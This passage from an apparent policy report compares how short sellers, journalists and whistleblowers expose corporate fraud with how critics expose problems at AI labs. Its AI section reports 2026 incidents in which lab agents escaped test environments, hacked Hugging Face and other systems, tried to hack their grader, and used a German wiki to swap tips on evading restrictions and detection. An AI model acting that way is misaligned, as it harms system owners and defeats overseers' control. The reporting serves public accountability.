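| $60 | $6 million | $1,212,500 loss |

The most she could gain is almost $4.8 million, if the shares became worthless. Her possible loss has no limit, because a share price can keep rising. A broker may also demand more collateral as the price rises, and a short seller who can't supply it has to buy the shares back at a loss, even if proof of the fraud arrives a month later.

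Short selling pays for research that nobody else would fund. But a short seller profits when the share price falls, so in the short run a false report that investors believe pays as well as a true one. If she buys the shares back within an hour of publication, she keeps her profit even if the company later refutes her, but when she waits a year to buy them back, her profit depends much more on whether she was right.

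### Whether short sellers find real fraud

Karpoff and Lou (2010), in *Short Sellers and Financial Misconduct*, studied companies that had misrepresented their accounts. Unusual short selling in these companies' shares rose steadily over the 19 months before the public learned of the problem, and rose most when the misconduct was severe. Some short sellers evidently spotted these companies well in advance.

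Karpoff and Lou also found that when there was more short selling, misconduct came to light sooner and false accounts had inflated the share price less. It is less clear whether the short sellers hastened the discovery, because a clumsy fraud would attract more of them and also be easier for an auditor or a journalist to notice. The long build-up in short selling also shows that short sellers can suspect a fraud for more than a year while ordinary investors are still buying the shares.

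Short selling might also discourage managers from cheating. *Short Selling and Earnings Management* (Fang, Huang and Karpoff, 2016) tested this using an SEC experiment with "price tests", rules that restricted short selling while a share price was falling. From 2005 to 2007, the SEC lifted these rules for an arbitrarily chosen third of the companies in the Russell 3000, an index covering nearly the whole US stock market. Because the choice had nothing to do with how honest the companies were, later differences between the two groups should have come from the rule change.

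Fang and colleagues measured discretionary accruals, the part of reported profit that depends on managers' judgement, such as how much to set aside for unpaid bills. Unusually high accruals can be a sign that managers are inflating their results. Accruals fell at the companies in the pilot and returned to their earlier level when it ended. So did the chance that a company would barely beat its profit target, another warning sign. Companies in the pilot were also more likely to be caught for frauds they had begun before it started.

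Other researchers dispute this evidence. Black, Desai and colleagues (2024) reassessed the indirect effects attributed to the pilot in *The SEC's Short-Sale Experiment*. They argue that such a study must confirm how the rule change could have influenced managers, because the choice of sample and statistical model can produce a significant result even when no such mechanism exists. In *The Road to False Positives*, the same team tried to reproduce published results from the pilot by following the papers' stated methods. Their closest matches were often far from the reported figures, and other reasonable choices of method did not give significant results. Fang and colleagues have replied.

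Randomisation only guarantees that the two groups of companies were alike at the start. Researchers still had to choose which companies to keep in the sample and how to measure manipulation. The evidence that short sellers recognise fraud early is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they deter it.

### Reports that mislead

Nobody has a reliable figure for the proportion of short reports that are false. Many accusations never reach a court or a regulator, and a company can be overvalued without having done anything wrong. Share prices offer an indirect test, since a price that falls after a report and then quickly recovers suggests investors overreacted.

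*Short and Distort* (2020), by the law professor Joshua Mitts, examines how share prices moved after 1,720 pseudonymous online attacks on medium-sized and large companies between 2010 and 2017. On average, the share price fell and then sharply recovered. Mitts attributes this pattern to manipulation through stock options and estimates the total mispricing at more than $20 billion. He also compared writing styles and found signs that some attackers returned under new names after investors stopped believing them. His results cannot be extended to short sellers who publish under their own names and have a reputation to lose.

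Even a well-known short seller may not be trustworthy. On 1 June 2026, a federal jury in Los Angeles convicted Andrew Left, the founder of Citron Research and one of the best-known activist short sellers, on 13 counts of securities fraud and acquitted him on four others. According to the Justice Department's *Activist Short Seller Convicted for $21M Stock Market Manipulation Scheme*, Left took a position in a company, published his opinion of it and quickly closed the position, often with orders he had placed in advance. He also used cheap options that expired within five days of publication, so he needed the price to move almost at once. Quartz (2026) reported that prosecutors also alleged he had taken payments from hedge funds for advance notice of his reports and hidden the payments with false invoices.

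When the government prosecuted the activist short seller Andrew Left, it did not try to prove that his criticisms of companies were false. *Criminal Conviction of Activist Short Seller Andrew Left Signals New Era*, an analysis by the law firm Fenwick, notes that regulators later pursued some of his targets for fraudulent practices. It describes the case as the first successful criminal prosecution of an activist short seller to focus on his trading instead of the substance of his research.

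Left had told readers that he might trade at any time. Prosecutors argued that he already knew he would and should have said so. The judge's jury instructions drew on the idea of a half-truth, a statement that misleads because of what it leaves out. Carson Block, who runs the short-selling firm Muddy Waters, objects that this rule was designed for companies that file with the SEC, and that Left owed his readers no such duty. Institutional Investor's *After Andrew Left's Conviction, Short Sellers Rewrite the Fine Print* reports that Muddy Waters now warns readers it intends to begin closing a substantial majority, "possibly all", of its position once a report is out.

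Short sellers in the United States can therefore still legally bet against a company and publish their reasons. The new legal risk comes from misleading readers about their own trades, even when the research is sound. In late August 2026, Left's conviction still stood, his sentencing was scheduled for August 31, and he had said he would appeal. Some investors were waiting for the result before deciding whether to keep funding activist short sellers. Bloomberg Law's *Andrew Left Case Maps New Fraud Frontier* (2026) cites lawyers who do not see the case as isolated, because a federal appeals court had recently revived charges against traders accused of misleading their social media followers about their trades.

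A rule that makes critics disclose their plans seems reasonable, because readers can then discount what they say. But if courts don't clearly define what counts as sufficient warning, a short seller may keep a correct suspicion private.

### How companies fight back

Companies often retaliate against their critics. Dyck and colleagues cite the economist Owen Lamont, who studied US companies that had fought short sellers with legal threats, lawsuits, requests for official investigations and manoeuvres to make their shares harder to borrow. Over the following year, these companies' shares returned about 2% a month less than expected. The short sellers had therefore been right, on average, that the shares were overpriced, though that does not mean each company was committing fraud.

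Journalists face similar pressure. When *Fortune* was preparing the first critical report on Enron, chief executive Jeffrey Skilling called the reporter unethical, and three executives flew to New York to persuade her editors that she was wrong. The chairman, Kenneth Lay, complained to the managing editor that the magazine was relying on a source who would profit if the share price fell. *Fortune* published the article anyway. A source's motive is a reason to check a claim carefully, but it does not make the claim false.

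Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, sided with the German payments company Wirecard against its critics. The *Financial Times* began questioning Wirecard's accounts in 2015, and in early 2019 it reported allegations of forged contracts at the company's Singapore office. Wirecard denied the reports and accused the newspaper of colluding with short sellers. In February 2019, BaFin banned new short positions in Wirecard's shares for two months. That April it filed a criminal complaint over suspected market manipulation that named short sellers and two *Financial Times* journalists.

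Wirecard collapsed in June 2020, after its auditor refused to approve the accounts and the company admitted that €1.9 billion supposedly held in bank accounts probably did not exist. Prosecutors in Munich dropped their investigation of the journalists a few months later. BaFin had treated a fall in the share price as a sign that critics were manipulating the market, but accurate reporting would also be expected to lower the price. While the investigation lasted, the *Financial Times* had to pay lawyers as well as reporters, which a freelance writer could not have afforded for long.

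### Reward, record and penalty

The outsiders who succeeded had information to work from. Greenberg said he read companies' SEC filings and interviewed their former employees, competitors and suppliers. US law requires listed companies to publish accounts regularly and in a standard form, so a critic can compare this year's figures with last year's or a rival's, then ask people who know the business about anything odd. AI labs' system cards don't follow a standard form, so they give critics much less to compare.

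Short sellers and journalists also had a reason to spend months on work that might lead nowhere. Short sellers do it for money. Journalists do it mostly for reputation, and Dyck and colleagues therefore do not expect the press to monitor smaller companies or more technical violations. A critic of AI labs who works for reputation would have the same reason to pursue a dramatic claim about a famous model rather than an error in a routine safety test's method.

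Finally, most of these critics faced a penalty for being wrong. A short seller who holds her position loses money if the company turns out to be sound. Journalists put their own names to the information in three-quarters of the cases that Dyck and colleagues examined, so a false accusation would have hurt their job prospects. Where critics could escape the penalty, as the pseudonymous writers in Mitts's study did by changing their names, a reward for moving the share price encouraged them to mislead.

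## Do rewards and legal protection bring insiders forward?

Journalists and short sellers can learn a lot from public documents, but they often need someone inside the company to confirm what those documents leave out. Dyck and colleagues point out that managers can commit few frauds, if any, without several employees knowing. So in most of the cases they studied, some employees probably knew about the fraud before an outsider exposed it, and either kept quiet or failed to get anyone's attention.

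A former management trainee at the energy company Dynegy tried hard to sell what he knew. According to a *Wall Street Journal* story that Dyck and colleagues summarise, he first bet against the company's shares, but stopped when he realised this broke insider-trading rules. He then gave his information to a short seller, who didn't pay him. A newspaper also refused to pay, the government would not hire him as a consultant, and a lawyer for shareholders gave him only a small consulting contract. He said he had faced threats and had to leave his home town.

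### The insider's calculation

Suppose an employee knows that her company is overcharging the government. If she weighs only her own interests and her conscience, she should speak up when:

chance of success × reward + relief > chance of retaliation × loss

An insider succeeds if the company pays a penalty and she receives a share of it. Relief is the benefit of no longer being part of the wrongdoing, such as a lower risk of prosecution or a clearer conscience. Avoiding legal liability seems to have been a motive in 35% of the cases in which Dyck and colleagues knew the employee's name. But a vice president who exposed the fraud at HealthSouth still received a 27-month prison sentence.

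Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) provide numbers for the rest of the formula in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, a study of more than 5,000 lawsuits in which whistleblowers accused companies of defrauding the US government. About 18.5% of the suits settled, for an average of $3.8 million, and whistleblowers kept about 20% of the money. An employee whose suit settles would therefore collect about $760,000 on average, and her expected reward when she files is 18.5% of that, or about $140,600.

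A whistleblower's expected loss of income is about $101,200. The average whistleblower had an income of about $75,000 a year before filing. Of those who had first complained inside the company, 37% said it had fired them and another 7% quit, so the chance of losing the job was about 44%. Whistleblowers took 1.1 years on average to find new work, which would cost $82,500 in pay. Their later incomes were also about $6,500 a year lower, averaged over those who lost their jobs and those who didn't. If the whole drop fell on the 44% who lost their jobs, each lost nearly $15,000 a year, or about $148,000 over ten years. Losing the job would then cost roughly $230,000 in total, and 44% of that is $101,200.

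| Situation | Expected reward | Expected loss | Balance before relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward | $0 | $101,200 | −$101,200 |
| No reward, half the risk of losing the job | $0 | $50,600 | −$50,600 |
| Reward, 18.5% chance of success | $140,600 | $101,200 | +$39,400 |
| Reward, 10% chance of success | $76,000 | $101,200 | −$25,200 |

On these figures, the reward alone makes speaking up worthwhile if the employee's chance of success is above about 13%. Legal protection can reduce her loss but offers no gain, so without a reward she still needs another reason to speak up, either conscience or fear of prosecution.

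More than four in five suits end without a settlement, so most whistleblowers risk the loss and receive nothing. Those who win wait about four years for the money. An employee with a mortgage could sensibly decide not to sue, even though suing pays off on average. The expected reward is also very uncertain. Among the employee lawsuits for which Dey and colleagues found court documents, the average settlement was about $15 million, four times the figure used here.

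Most employees have to guess these numbers. Heese and Leonelli (2025) note in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* that employees often haven't heard of regulators' whistleblower programmes, or doubt that a regulator would investigate their tip. An employee who thinks her tip has almost no chance of success will ignore even a very large reward.

### What rewards do

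The lawsuits in this example are qui tam suits, in which a private person sues over fraud against the government and keeps part of the money recovered. Congress created them in 1863 to catch suppliers cheating the Union Army, and raised the rewards in 1986. The whistleblower files the complaint under seal so the Justice Department can investigate without the company's knowledge. A successful whistleblower keeps 15% to 25% of the money if the department joins the case, or 25% to 30% if it declines and she continues alone.

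Health-care companies are especially likely to face these suits because the government pays so many of their bills. In the class-action study, employees detected 7 of 17 health-care frauds (41%) but only 19 of 135 frauds in other industries (14%). Dyck and colleagues attribute the difference to the rewards. The difference remained after they controlled for whether an industry was regulated and how many layers of management its companies tended to have. But 17 frauds is a small sample, and health care may differ in other ways. For example, a billing clerk can see a claim for a treatment that never took place, while few employees can see how head office calculates its profits.

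The successful qui tam whistleblowers in that study received $46.7 million on average. This figure comes from three awards, of $35 million, $35 million and $70 million, in cases that took five to ten years. The list of cases shows the same executive beside both $35 million awards, so the average appears to cover only two people and is a poor guide to what an ordinary employee can expect.

Dey and colleagues tested more directly whether money brings people forward. Each US appeals court sets rules for the district courts in its region, and three appeals-court decisions made qui tam suits more lucrative in some regions but not others. In 1994, one court limited the Justice Department's power to block settlements in cases it had not joined. In 2002, another let whistleblowers recover more than the damages in their original complaint, and in 2007 a third allowed penalties far larger than the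 damages. After these decisions, whistleblowers filed 6.9% more suits in the affected district courts relative to the others.

That is a modest increase, about seven extra suits for every hundred. But the decisions only raised rewards that were already large, so introducing a reward where none existed could have a much bigger effect.

Qui tam suits give an employee who hopes for a reward good reason to stay away from journalists, which is a drawback for outside critics. The law bars claims that someone has already made public, and a judge can dismiss a case if the whistleblower discusses it while it is under seal, usually for about two years. As a result, the public may learn about the fraud later, even though the government learns about it sooner.

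Since 2011, the Dodd-Frank Act has rewarded people who expose fraud against investors with 10% to 30% of what the SEC and other agencies collect, provided the penalties exceed $1 million. In the programme's first ten years, the SEC received more than 52,000 tips and paid over $1.1 billion to 214 people, according to Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work*. That averages about $5 million per recipient but only $21,000 per tip. Many tips were probably weak, so an employee with solid evidence could expect far more than $21,000. Chicago Booth also cites a Bloomberg investigation that found the programme often ignored its own rules and kept much of its work from the public.

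The number of tips does not show whether companies now commit less fraud. Berger and Lee studied this question in *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022). The law applied to every listed US company at almost the same time, so they had no unaffected group for comparison. However, 17 states and the District of Columbia already rewarded people who exposed fraud against the state, including financial fraud. If one of those states' pension funds owned shares in a company, misleading investors could count as defrauding the state. Dodd-Frank should have changed less for companies already facing this risk.

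Berger and Lee compared the two groups using the accounts of more than 1,800 companies from 2008 to 2014. At the newly exposed companies, the estimated probability of fraud fell by 12% to 22% relative to the others. Taking the middle of that range, they calculate that the law prevented fraud at about 1.9% of large listed companies. State laws that offered whistleblowers more money had a larger effect.

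Those probabilities come from the F-score, a formula that uses warning signs in a company's accounts to estimate how likely it is that the company manipulated them. This lets researchers include fraud that nobody has caught. But managers could also lower the score by learning to make their accounts look less suspicious, without becoming any more honest. In *The deterrent effect of the SEC Whistleblower Program*, Wiedman and Zhu (2023) also found that financial reporting fraud became significantly less likely after the programme began. Berger and Lee did not estimate the programme's costs, so their result cannot show whether its benefits outweigh them.

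### Do rewards attract false claims?

Critics argue that rewards tempt disgruntled employees to make baseless accusations and to go straight to the authorities instead of letting the company fix the problem. Most qui tam suits fail. In a 2019 version of their paper, Dey and colleagues wrote that a settlement rate of only 30% raised the concern that rewards trigger many meritless allegations. But some employees whose suits failed may have been right and unable to prove it.

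Bigger rewards do not seem to have attracted mainly bad cases. In the 2021 version of their paper, Dey and colleagues found that the average case got better after the three appeals-court decisions. The Justice Department spent 36.5% longer investigating the average complaint, which it would have little reason to do if more complaints were hopeless. The share of cases it joined rose by about 3%, as did the share that ended in a settlement. Employees were also no less likely to report the problem inside the company first.

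The settlement rate is the least convincing of these measures. The 1994 decision made it easier for a company and a whistleblower to settle without the government's agreement, so settlements could have become more common in that region even if the accusations were no better. The longer investigations are stronger evidence, although officials may also have spent more time on cases because more money was at stake.

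Dyck and colleagues tried to answer the same objection by comparing the share of shareholder lawsuits they had screened out as frivolous in health care and in other industries. They report 36.7% in health care and 57.8% elsewhere. However, their table lists 13 frivolous suits out of 30 in health care, which is 43%, and with so few suits a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. The comparison is also only indirect evidence about false accusations by employees, because shareholders filed these suits, not whistleblowers.

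The evidence therefore counts against the claim that larger rewards mostly produce worthless accusations, but it does not show how many honest companies have had to defend themselves against false accusations.

### Retaliation and protection

Of the 17 employee whistleblowers whose names Dyck and colleagues knew, 14 (82%) said that the company had fired them, pushed them into quitting or significantly changed their duties. Many also said they had to move to another industry or town. The engineer who exposed Northeast Utilities said he wouldn't do it again, and a lawyer for the Xerox whistleblower said his client would never get another job in corporate America.

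Many employees avoid giving their names. The share who did not identify themselves is 45% in the draft's introduction but 37% (10 of 27) in its list of cases. Since all of these employees chose to speak, others who expected worse treatment probably kept quiet, so the true risk of speaking up may be higher than the sample suggests.

Dey and colleagues studied a much larger sample, and their results were less bleak. They read the lawsuits of 897 employees who had complained internally before going to the authorities. In 60% of cases the employee said the company had ignored the problem, and in only 6% that it had opened an investigation. About a fifth of the employees reported no retaliation. These are only one side's claims, and employees whose companies fixed the problem would have had little reason to sue. Complaining internally is therefore probably safer than it appears from these figures.

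The researchers also traced the careers of 89 whistleblowers through a professional networking site. In 52% of cases the next job was at least as good as the old one, and in 10% it was worse. Another 21% became self-employed. These results may overstate how well whistleblowers fared, because someone whose career had collapsed might not keep an online profile. The estimate of lost income may also be too low, because it relies on the typical income of each person's neighbourhood, so a whistleblower who lost half her salary but kept her house would appear to have lost nothing.

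Besides banning retaliation, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act required listed companies to set up a confidential channel for complaints about accounting. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that these measures brought more employees forward. Employees' share of detections fell from 18% to 13% after the Act. They suggest that protecting an employee's job does little for her if her colleagues shun her or she is no longer promoted, and doesn't help if the fraud bankrupts the company.

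But the later figure rests on only five cases, too few to show that the protections failed. With a sample this small, the employees' share would have had to rise to about a third for the change to be reliably distinguishable from chance. When frauds are weighted by settlement size, the employees' share actually rose, from 15% to 24%. The Act may have had a moderate effect in either direction that this study could not detect.

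There is better evidence that employees speak up more when losing a job costs them less. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) studied large increases in unemployment benefits, which replace some lost income but are unrelated to whistleblowing. After benefits rose, employees filed more complaints with the workplace safety regulator. The regulator also found more violations and imposed more penalties, so at least some of the extra complaints were valid. The effect appeared mainly at companies where retaliation was more likely, such as those with poor employee relations, as one would expect if fear of dismissal had been keeping employees quiet.

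### What non-disclosure agreements suppress

A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) adds to what an insider could lose by speaking out, because an employer can sue someone who breaks it. *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2022) cites survey evidence that NDAs bind 57% of American workers. Many cover far more than trade secrets. *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Holstead, Huang and Pinto, 2025) describes a collection of employment contracts in which 97% protected anything the employer considered confidential. The tobacco company Brown & Williamson used its agreements with Jeffrey Wigand, a former employee, to stop him from talking about the health risks of cigarettes, and CBS at first held back an interview it had filmed with him.

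After the MeToo movement drew attention to NDAs that hid sexual harassment, California, New Jersey and Illinois passed laws against using NDAs to conceal certain kinds of misconduct at work. The laws took effect between January 2019 and January 2020. Sockin and his co-authors used millions of reviews from Glassdoor, where people rate their employers, to compare these three states with others, and industries where NDAs are common with those where they are rarer.

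According to the Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026), employers' average rating fell about 6% after the laws, and mentions of harassment rose 24%. Reviewers wrote roughly 8% more about their workplace's drawbacks but no more about its good points. They also concealed less about themselves, which suggests they feared retaliation less. In their 2022 version, Sockin and colleagues also found signs of more complaints to the federal agencies that handle discrimination and workplace safety.

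Ratings apparently fell because employees were revealing more about existing problems. Workplaces are unlikely to have got worse, since *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent*, an early draft by deHaan, Wang and colleagues (2026), reports that safety and other working conditions improved after states limited NDAs. Employers may have responded to the revelations by fixing some of the problems.

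Some of this information also reached the press. Holstead and colleagues followed news coverage of 2,293 listed companies from 2018 to 2021. After the laws, companies based in the three states had about 0.24 more articles written about them per quarter than would otherwise be expected, against an average of 3.9. Negative articles and articles citing employees or anonymous sources both became more common. Share prices reacted more strongly to the negative articles, so investors were apparently learning something new from them.

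The increase came from companies with many employees and from those that already received a lot of coverage. A large workforce makes it harder to work out who talked, and journalists have more reason to pursue a famous company. The amount of news about finances did not change, which fits the laws' narrow scope. California's covered unlawful acts at work, while New Jersey's and Illinois's covered only discrimination, harassment and retaliation. None of them would have freed an employee to reveal a company's misleading safety claims if those claims broke no law.

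Laws that weaken NDAs can also have drawbacks. *Anti-Harassment Policy and the Startup Labor Market* (Chen, Ma and Zhang, 2026) found that startups affected by such laws hired fewer women and raised less venture capital, apparently because the laws increased their perceived legal risk. The startups also promoted more women.

### Cause and correlation

The strongest causal evidence is for the claim that larger rewards lead to more lawsuits. Appeals courts assign cases to judges at random, and the timing of the three decisions was probably unrelated to how much fraud there was in each region. Dey and colleagues found no significant difference in trends between the affected courts and the others before the decisions. They also checked whether the government had become keener to pursue fraud, and found that cases the Justice Department brought without a whistleblower changed much less than the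 qui tam suits did. With only three decisions, though, some other change in the same regions could still have distorted the result.

The studies of unemployment benefits and NDAs also rely on changes that individual companies did not choose, so a causal reading is plausible. The NDA laws, however, arrived with a great deal of publicity. Sockin and colleagues attribute 20% to 30% of the change in reviews to news coverage of NDAs, and they saw a similar but temporary change after the scandal over the film producer Harvey Weinstein, more than a year before the laws. Part of the apparent effect of a legal right may therefore come from hearing that other people are speaking out.

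The health-care comparison is only a correlation, because it sets one industry against all the others. The Sarbanes-Oxley comparison has no group unaffected by the law, and the employees' share could have fallen because auditors were catching more fraud. It is unclear how much of whistleblowers' lost income resulted from speaking up. Dey and colleagues compared 86 whistleblowers with coworkers of similar age and position, but they could not tell whether those coworkers had known about the fraud, or whether the whistleblowers had a temperament that would have affected their careers anyway.

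## What have outside critics of AI labs found, and what changed?

Nobody has counted who exposes problems at AI labs the way Dyck and colleagues counted who detects corporate fraud. They could start from a list of lawsuits and use the size of each settlement as a rough measure of how serious the case was. Critics of AI labs have neither, but the same coding works on a small scale. For each case, it records what the lab claimed or promised, who started the exposure, what information they used, and what the lab or the state did next.

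The table covers twelve hand-picked disputes from 2024 to 2026. All of them became prominent, so their proportions are not estimates for disputes in general. Several are allegations or omissions, not proven falsehoods. Where a lab reported its own failure, the claim at issue is the general assumption that a safeguard was working.

| Case | Claim or promise | Who exposed the gap | Information used | What followed |
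|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI safety team, 2024 | 20% of computing power for research on controlling superhuman AI | Jan Leike, the team's departing co-leader | Inside knowledge | OpenAI dissolved the team |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | Google would publish safety reports for major models | TechCrunch, a news site | No report at release | Google published a short one three weeks after release |
| OpenAI's o3, 2025 | Outsiders had tested the model before release | METR, which said it had little time | Its own work as a tester | No visible change |
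| xAI safety framework, 2025 | Final version due by 10 May | The Midas Project, a campaign group | The public deadline | xAI published it in August |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, 2026 | OpenAI would follow its own safety framework | The Midas Project | The framework and the system card | OpenAI denied any breach |
| Anthropic staff survey, 2026 | No participant thought the model met a risk threshold | METR | Private correspondence | METR expected a corrected text |
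| GPT-5.5, 2026 | Final safeguards blocked serious cyber misuse | UK AISI, which could not confirm this | Testing before release | OpenAI released the model |
| Hugging Face breach, 2026 | Test agents stayed contained | OpenAI | Internal information | OpenAI paused some tests |
| Anthropic breach, 2026 | Test agents stayed contained | Anthropic | Internal information | Anthropic paused some tests |
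| German wiki, 2026 | OpenAI had been open about its agents' escapes | Outside researchers | Traces on the wiki | More pressure for regulation |
| Bioweapon filters, 2026 | Filters covered Anthropic's models | Anthropic | Internal information | Anthropic revised a risk rating |
| Research speedup, 2026 | AI had not yet doubled Anthropic's pace | METR | The private risk report | Anthropic kept its rating |

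Of these twelve problems, labs exposed three themselves, evaluators four, the Midas Project two, and a journalist, a departing employee and a group of researchers one each. In the fraud study, auditors, the nearest equivalent to evaluators, detected only about a tenth of cases. But METR and AISI could investigate only because the labs had given them access. OpenAI and Anthropic account for ten of the twelve cases, perhaps because they publish more and give more outsiders access than their rivals.

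The most common consequence in the last column is a new or corrected document. Several cases had no visible consequence, and the column lists no fines or court judgments.

### Promises are easier to check than facts

Critics working from public documents mostly caught labs breaking promises. In 2023, Google and other companies promised the White House that they would publish safety reports for major new models. On 25 March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one. TechCrunch reported this on 3 April, and Google replied that the model was experimental and that a report would come once it was generally available. Google published a brief model card on 16 April, two months before general availability, so the criticism may have sped up its publication. That August, 60 British parliamentarians still accused the company of breaking the safety commitments it had made at a 2024 summit in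 Seoul. Google said it was meeting those commitments.

The Midas Project's allegation against OpenAI shows the limits of this method. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. In February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it had rated as a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misalignment for such a model, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous, and that the safeguards applied only to models that combined high cyber ability with an ability to act alone for long periods. It said this model lacked the second ability. Anyone could see the problem by reading the two documents, but OpenAI knew most about whether the model could act alone for long periods.

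Facts about a lab's internal conduct usually came from someone with inside access. In 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a team working on how to control AI more capable than people. Outsiders can't see how a lab allocates its computing power, and they learned of a problem when Leike resigned in May 2024 and wrote that his team had struggled to get enough. *Fortune* then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received the promised share. Few others could have spoken so freely, since OpenAI's exit agreements at the time barred many former employees from criticising the company.

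### The summer 2026 incidents

According to AP's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Both companies said they were pausing some evaluations while they added monitoring and other safeguards.

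OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic's chief executive wrote that the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them, according to *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026).

In both cases the lab made the announcement, but OpenAI's voluntary disclosure was incomplete. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reports that researchers later discovered an earlier episode that OpenAI had kept quiet about. OpenAI's agents had taken over a German programming wiki, made more than 15,000 edits, and used the site as a message board to swap tips on evading restrictions and detection.

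A lab's account of one incident is not evidence that there were no others, though a reader who saw only OpenAI's July announcement could reasonably have concluded that the company reported such incidents promptly. The owner of a hacked website can see the damage but may not be able to tell whose agents did it, so someone has to trace it to a lab. Outsiders were able to do that here because the agents had left thousands of edits on someone else's site. They would have found nothing if the agents had done the same thing on OpenAI's own servers.

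The gap in Anthropic's bioweapon filters was one of these more hidden problems. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters did not run on any traffic through the platforms Anthropic uses to collect human feedback on its models. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. A contractor might have noticed the model answering a question it should have refused, but had no obvious way to know that a filter was supposed to be on. As ai.rud.is noticed, Anthropic also retroactively revised one of its chemical and biological risk ratings when it disclosed the gap.

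Politicians reacted to the breaches within weeks. On 4 August, the congressman Josh Gottheimer cited them in *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026) and called for mandatory rules. On 3 September, the state lawmakers behind three AI safety laws called the incidents "a warning shot to us all" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). Politicians were therefore already paying attention when, a few days later, a single resignation letter got much of the credit for it.

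### METR and the missing survey answer

METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report got much less attention. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. The model scored near the maximum on most of the company's autonomy tests, so those tests could no longer rule out much. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff.

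Anyone could see this weakness from the published documents. Mowshowitz objected to it in *Claude Opus 4.6*, his newsletter commentary on the system card, writing "Yikes" about the use of a staff survey. METR could go further because Anthropic gave it the survey questions, answered its queries and summarised what happened after the survey.

The key question was whether, within three months and with modest improvements to the software around it, the model could stand in for an entry-level Anthropic researcher. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so sixteen employees who each saw a 40% chance would have given the same answers as sixteen who thought it impossible. Anthropic also told staff, in the survey's title and opening line, that it would use the survey to decide whether the model had reached the next risk level, and one heading referred to capabilities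 "we don't expect to see".

Five of the 16 participants at first chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. But METR learned in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic thought it was clear that this person had been answering a different question, but METR still considered the summary inaccurate because Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". In fact, 15 people put the chance below 50%, some only after the follow-up, and one gave no direct answer.

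The public could already read in the system card that five people first answered differently, but only the private correspondence showed that one of them never gave a direct answer. The error is small, and no outsider could have found it without Anthropic's help.

METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April. On 27 April, it delivered two versions of its review. The original assessed the Risk Report as it stood. The updated version left out two objections because METR expected Anthropic to acknowledge the missing answer and restore the word "modest" to the Risk Report's description of the software improvements. METR advised readers to use the original. Because METR wrote both versions, they are evidence that it expected corrections, not that Anthropic had already made them.

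Seven objections remained in the updated version, and METR classed four as significant. The first was that the answer options were too coarse. The second was that people are poor at judging how much AI affects their work, as METR had found in earlier experiments with software developers. The third was that Anthropic had not shown that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields. The fourth was that AI could speed up research enormously while people still chose its direction, so ruling out full automation did not rule out the danger. The expected edits would make Anthropic's description of its evidence more accurate but would not strengthen the evidence.

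METR nonetheless agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests suggested this and months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. METR said it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. The reviewers had found a poor argument for a conclusion they believed, which still matters because Anthropic might use the same kind of argument for a more capable model.

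Reviews had changed Anthropic's documents before. In the pilot review, METR (2025) recorded that both its own review and Anthropic's report on sabotage risk went through several revisions. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed two versions of a similar report on Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March, and expected the public text to eventually resemble the later one. In this case Anthropic had already written the new version, so this is firmer evidence that a reviewer with access can get a lab to change its text.

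METR also recommended that Anthropic report earlier signs of accelerating research, such as how efficiently it was training its models. By August, Anthropic was publishing its view of how much AI had sped up its research, and METR then checked that view against the private figures. METR's advice may have contributed, but Anthropic was already monitoring its pace of progress in February.

### What Jacob Coxon's resignation changed

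On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, and wrote that both companies were racing towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and "gambling with our lives". AP reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

Coxon's main factual claim was that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He revealed no hidden test results or unreported incidents. Colleagues soon supported him, including Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct, and that he himself saw a greater than 10% risk of AI wiping out humanity within ten years. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc,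 2026).

AI companies had already warned of such dangers for years, so Coxon would probably not count as a detector under Dyck and colleagues' rules. He is closer to Sherron Watkins at Enron, whom the public remembers although the exposure did not begin with her. But he did far more than any evaluator to publicise the danger.

The most direct effect was in Congress. Reuters' *'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) describes a broader reaction than to earlier warnings by lab employees, including from lawmakers who seldom engage with AI policy. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members called for urgent action within three days. Republican Anna Paulina Luna wanted a special session on AI, and Democratic senator Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee. Many of these statements responded to Coxon by name, so it is fair to say he caused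 them.

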